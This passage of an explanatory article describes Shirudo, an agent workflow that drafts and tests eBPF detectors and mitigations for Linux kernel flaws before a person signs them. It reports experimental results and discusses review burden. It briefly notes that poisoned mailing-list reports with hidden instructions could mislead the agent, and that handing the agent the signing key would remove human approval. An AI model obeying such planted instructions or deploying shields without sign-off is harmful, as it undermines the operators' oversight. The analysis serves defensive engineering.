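Fastabend and colleagues want an agent to do most of the work before approval. For the hypothetical driver whose function `set_label` copies a label of any length into a 64-byte field, the process would look like this:

1. **Read.** The agent follows sources such as the archive of the kernel's mailing lists and finds a report of the flaw, or the fix that adds the length check.
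2. **Reproduce.** It writes a program that sends the driver a 200-byte label and confirms on a test machine that this overwrites memory.
3. **Write.** It chooses a hook and writes an eBPF program.
4. **Test.** It runs the reproducer again with the shield loaded, then runs normal programs to check that they still work.
5. **Approve.** A person examines the shield and the test results, decides whether the side effects are acceptable, and signs the shield.

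Shirudo's input and output are structured data, which an agent can read more reliably than messages formatted for people. If the verifier rejects a program, the agent can use the error to correct the program and try again.

Signing, publishing and loading a upatch work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it. In Bisi's description of the workflow, an engineer or security team writes the upatch, so a company could use Shirudo without any AI.

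An agent lets a company prepare for flaws that don't yet look urgent. The fix for Copy Fail was public for four weeks before the exploit, but it was one of many fixes, and few people had reason to pick it out. Engineers can't write a stopgap for every fix on the chance that one will matter. An agent might be able to draft and test them all for the company to keep in reserve. On 29 April, a company with such a draft could have started by checking the draft's side effects. Attackers can use agents to read the same fixes, so defenders keep this advantage only if they prepare drafts routinely.

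Anyone can post to a public mailing list, so an attacker could use one to try to mislead the agent with a false report or hidden instructions. A reproducer taken from the internet is attack code, so it should run only on an isolated machine.

### Detectors for 489 flaws

The October experiment is the main published evidence on how well this works. Fastabend and colleagues selected 489 severe CVEs from June to September 2026 that they could reproduce. A language model then wrote a *detector* for each, a program that reports attempts to exploit the flaw but doesn't stop them.

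| Result | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded and passed a health check and the reproducer test | 317 | 64.8% |
| Failed because a kernel module was missing | 89 | 18.2% |
| Failed because the verifier rejected the program | 34 | 7.0% |
| Failed because the function to hook was inlined or missing | 22 | 4.5% |
| Not generated because the source reference was unknown | 20 | 4.1% |
| Failed because the kernel refused to attach the program | 7 | 1.4% |

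In 89 cases, the largest group of failures, the flaw was in a driver that the test machine didn't have, so the detector had nothing to attach to. We can infer little about the model's ability from these failures. Without them, 317 of 400 detectors worked, or 79 per cent. This is a fairer measure of the model's work, provided that the 89 would have succeeded about as often as the rest. An operator whose machines use one of those drivers still has an untested detector.

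The 34 programs that the verifier rejected are more clearly the model's failures, although the verifier sometimes rejects a harmless program because it can't prove it safe. The 22 failures from inlined or missing functions have the same cause as some problems with live patches and the older research guards. A more capable agent could probably fix some of the 22 by attaching the detector to the calling function or to a single instruction.

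The selection of flaws made the task easier, because an agent that can reproduce a flaw can test its own work. For other flaws it would have to rely on reading the code, and its success rate would probably be lower. The kernel team was publishing about 13 CVEs a day in May and about 33 a day by September, so the total from June to September was probably between 1,600 and 4,000. If all 489 flaws in the experiment were in the kernel, as seems likely from the types of failure, it covered between an eighth and a third of that total.

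The counts also don't include false alarms. A detector that reports every label passes the reproducer test, as does one that reports only labels longer than 64 bytes, but the first would be useless on a machine that sets labels all day.

### From 317 detectors to 30 mitigations

A detector doesn't protect the machine, so the number of mitigations matters more. By October, Fastabend and colleagues had 30 verified mitigations, about 9 per cent of the 317 working detectors and 6 per cent of all 489 flaws. They say that how many of the 317 can become mitigations is an open question. The developers may not have tried to convert the other detectors yet, so these figures don't give a success rate.

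A detector for the label flaw shows why the conversion is difficult:

```c
SEC("kprobe/set_label")                /* run when set_label starts */
int BPF_KPROBE(watch_label, struct widget *w,
               const char *src, size_t len)
{
        if (len > 64)                  /* the label won't fit */
                report_label(len);     /* tell the operator */
        return 0;                      /* set_label runs either way */
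}
```

This program only has to read one number. It can attach to nearly any function, and a similar program can attach to a single instruction inside a function. If the detector reports a harmless label by mistake, the operator gets an unnecessary message, but the user's program keeps running. The detector can still be useful if it runs slightly too late.

A mitigation has to act before the damage, at a point where the kernel can safely abandon the operation. The kernel can rarely do this deep inside a function, where it may already hold a lock, and for most functions it doesn't let an eBPF program force an error return instead. So whoever writes the mitigation has to look for an earlier point where the kernel lets a program refuse the operation.

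In the example, the agent would want to refuse only labels longer than 64 bytes, but it can't make `set_label` return an error. It can refuse all labels at the LSM hook for `ioctl`. If it couldn't recognise label requests there, it could refuse all access to the driver. Each successive hook is easier to use, but the shield blocks more legitimate work. Fastabend and colleagues often had to widen mitigations in this way. The rule against Copy Fail similarly refuses all AF_ALG sockets.

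Better models may not raise the number of mitigations much while the kernel offers so few places to refuse an operation. The older research guards PET and KARMA use no language model, yet each covered more than 90 per cent of the flaws its developers examined. Both let a guard abandon a faulty function, which a Shirudo shield usually can't do. Their developers also chose different flaws, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Shirudo's, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the available hooks matter more than who or what writes the mitigation. If so, the plan to let eBPF programs change the results of more kernel functions may help Shirudo more than the next version of Codex.

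### AI-written firewall rules and fixes

Language models have had mixed results writing other kinds of mitigation and writing fixes. In the *WAPP* tests, a model's firewall rule for a login field made no mistakes, but its rule for a comment field, where people can write almost anything, blocked legitimate comments and missed some attacks. A shield at an early hook has a similar problem, because legitimate requests and attacks may look the same there.

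Kroah-Hartman estimates that even the best AI-written patches to the kernel's source code are wrong a quarter of the time. This is one maintainer's impression, not a measurement, and it concerns patches before review. A wrong fix on a mailing list wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a wrong shield is already running on the company's servers once a hurried operator has signed it. But a shield can be simpler than a fix, because it can block an operation that a fix would have to make work correctly.

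*L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises Kroah-Hartman's August talk and describes language models as very powerful pattern-matching tools that find many bugs by matching patterns. If that is right, agents should be best at writing shields for familiar mistakes, such as a missing length check. They would have more trouble with flaws that depend on the order in which several tasks run, and shields for those flaws are also harder to test.

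Cisco and OpenAI have published demonstrations as well as the October counts. According to Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026), Cisco reported that Shirudo had blocked attempts to exploit Java4Shell and a flaw in PHP, a language for web applications. Frontier points out that the companies' demonstrations show that the workflow can work, but not that it is reliable in production. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

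### A shield that stops only one exploit

A shield can pass its test and still leave the flaw open. Suppose the agent's reproducer sends a 200-byte label, and the agent can read the length at its chosen hook. If it writes a shield that rejects labels of 128 bytes or more, the reproducer fails and ordinary short labels still work, but an attacker can send 100 bytes and overwrite 36 bytes of memory. Java4Shell carries a similar risk because its public demonstrations use a repeated letter. A rule that looks for that letter stops all of them but gives almost no protection against other attacks.

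The developers reply that the agent generates test cases as part of its work and doesn't rely on a single exploit. According to Linuxiac, teams can also test a shield against legitimate workloads. These tests help, but an agent that has misunderstood the flaw may repeat the mistake in its tests. If it wrongly concludes that labels become dangerous at 128 bytes, it will probably test 127 and 128, and both results will look correct.

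A person or a separate agent that hasn't seen the shield could write some of the tests. Tests for the label flaw should include labels of 64 and 65 bytes and requests from 32-bit programs, which use a different hook. Once the official fix exists, a tester can send the same requests to a corrected kernel and to a faulty kernel with the shield. If the corrected kernel rejects a request that the shield allows, the shield has a gap. If the shield blocks a request that the corrected kernel accepts, the operator has to weigh that side effect.

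Side effects are hard to find because they depend on what each company does with its machines. Zorz explains that blocking an operation outright can take a service offline if normal requests use the same operation. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of a public search service, which receives a much wider range of requests than an internal tool running the same software. A shield that works for the internal tool may break the public service. An agent can replay the requests it has been given, but it can't test a monthly backup job that nobody has told it about.

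### What an operator can approve

Goodtech considers it legitimate to worry that an AI adding rules to the kernel could introduce new bugs or block legitimate applications. Shirudo's makers respond that agents only propose and test shields, and that a person must validate them before they are deployed. The verifier catches some memory errors and endless loops, and an operator can watch a shield in monitoring mode before enforcing it. None of these steps guarantees that the shield blocks the right thing, so a lot depends on how carefully the person checks it.

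It is less clear how much the makers want to automate. Cisco (2026) describes the goal as infrastructure that is secure by default and able to defend itself, which sounds like a system that acts without human approval. But in June, executives from both companies also stressed human oversight, according to *Cisco and OpenAI outline AI's growing role in cyber defence* (Mitchell, 2026). Shirudo's design follows the more cautious position, because an agent can't deploy anything without the signing key. An operator could remove that safeguard without changing Shirudo's code by giving the agent access to the key.

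MoveTheNeedle.news notes that the time an agent saves in drafting matters only if people can verify and approve the result quickly. Cloudflare took 26 to 30 hours to block Copy Fail on all its servers, and its engineers spent much of that time making sure the rule wouldn't break anything. An agent that wrote the program in ten minutes might have saved them about ten hours, but the survey of hundreds of thousands of servers would still have taken just as long. Fastabend and colleagues want to mitigate critical flaws in much less than a day. To do that, a company would need to automate the survey too, or accept more risk.

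The number of shields would also make review difficult. The 317 working detectors came from about four months of flaws, or between two and three a day. If each became a mitigation that took two hours to review, the work would fill most of a working day, seven days a week. Kernel maintainers already have this problem with AI-written reports. A reviewer who has approved fifty good shields may also read the next one less carefully.

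Companies could reduce the work by sharing shields. Zorz quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who argues in the company's announcement that teams using the same software can build on each other's protections. Cisco and OpenAI hope eventually to publish tested shields alongside the disclosure of a flaw, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Then one group of experts could review the code for everyone, as a distributor does with a live patch, and each company would only have to test for side effects on its own machines. But a mistake in a shared shield could reach many companies at once.

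A signature records that someone approved a shield, but not what that person understood about it. Frontier argues that buyers should also know who or what wrote a mitigation, what it blocks, when it expires and how they can remove it. Shirudo's log records some of this information, such as which machines loaded the shield. The shield's author has to explain what it blocks, and if the author is an AI agent, the reviewer has to check that explanation against the code.

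LeMagIT wrote in its headline that Shirudo was still far from blocking every attack, and compared its shields to *rustines*, the patches for punctured bicycle inner tubes. The October results support this, since with 30 mitigations for 489 flaws, an operator would still be waiting for the real fix in most cases. Detectors are further along, and a company could reasonably let an agent deploy them with less human review than shields, because a faulty detector doesn't block anyone's work. The company would still need to limit detectors, because one on a busy function can slow the machine, and one that copies too much data into its reports can leak passwords.
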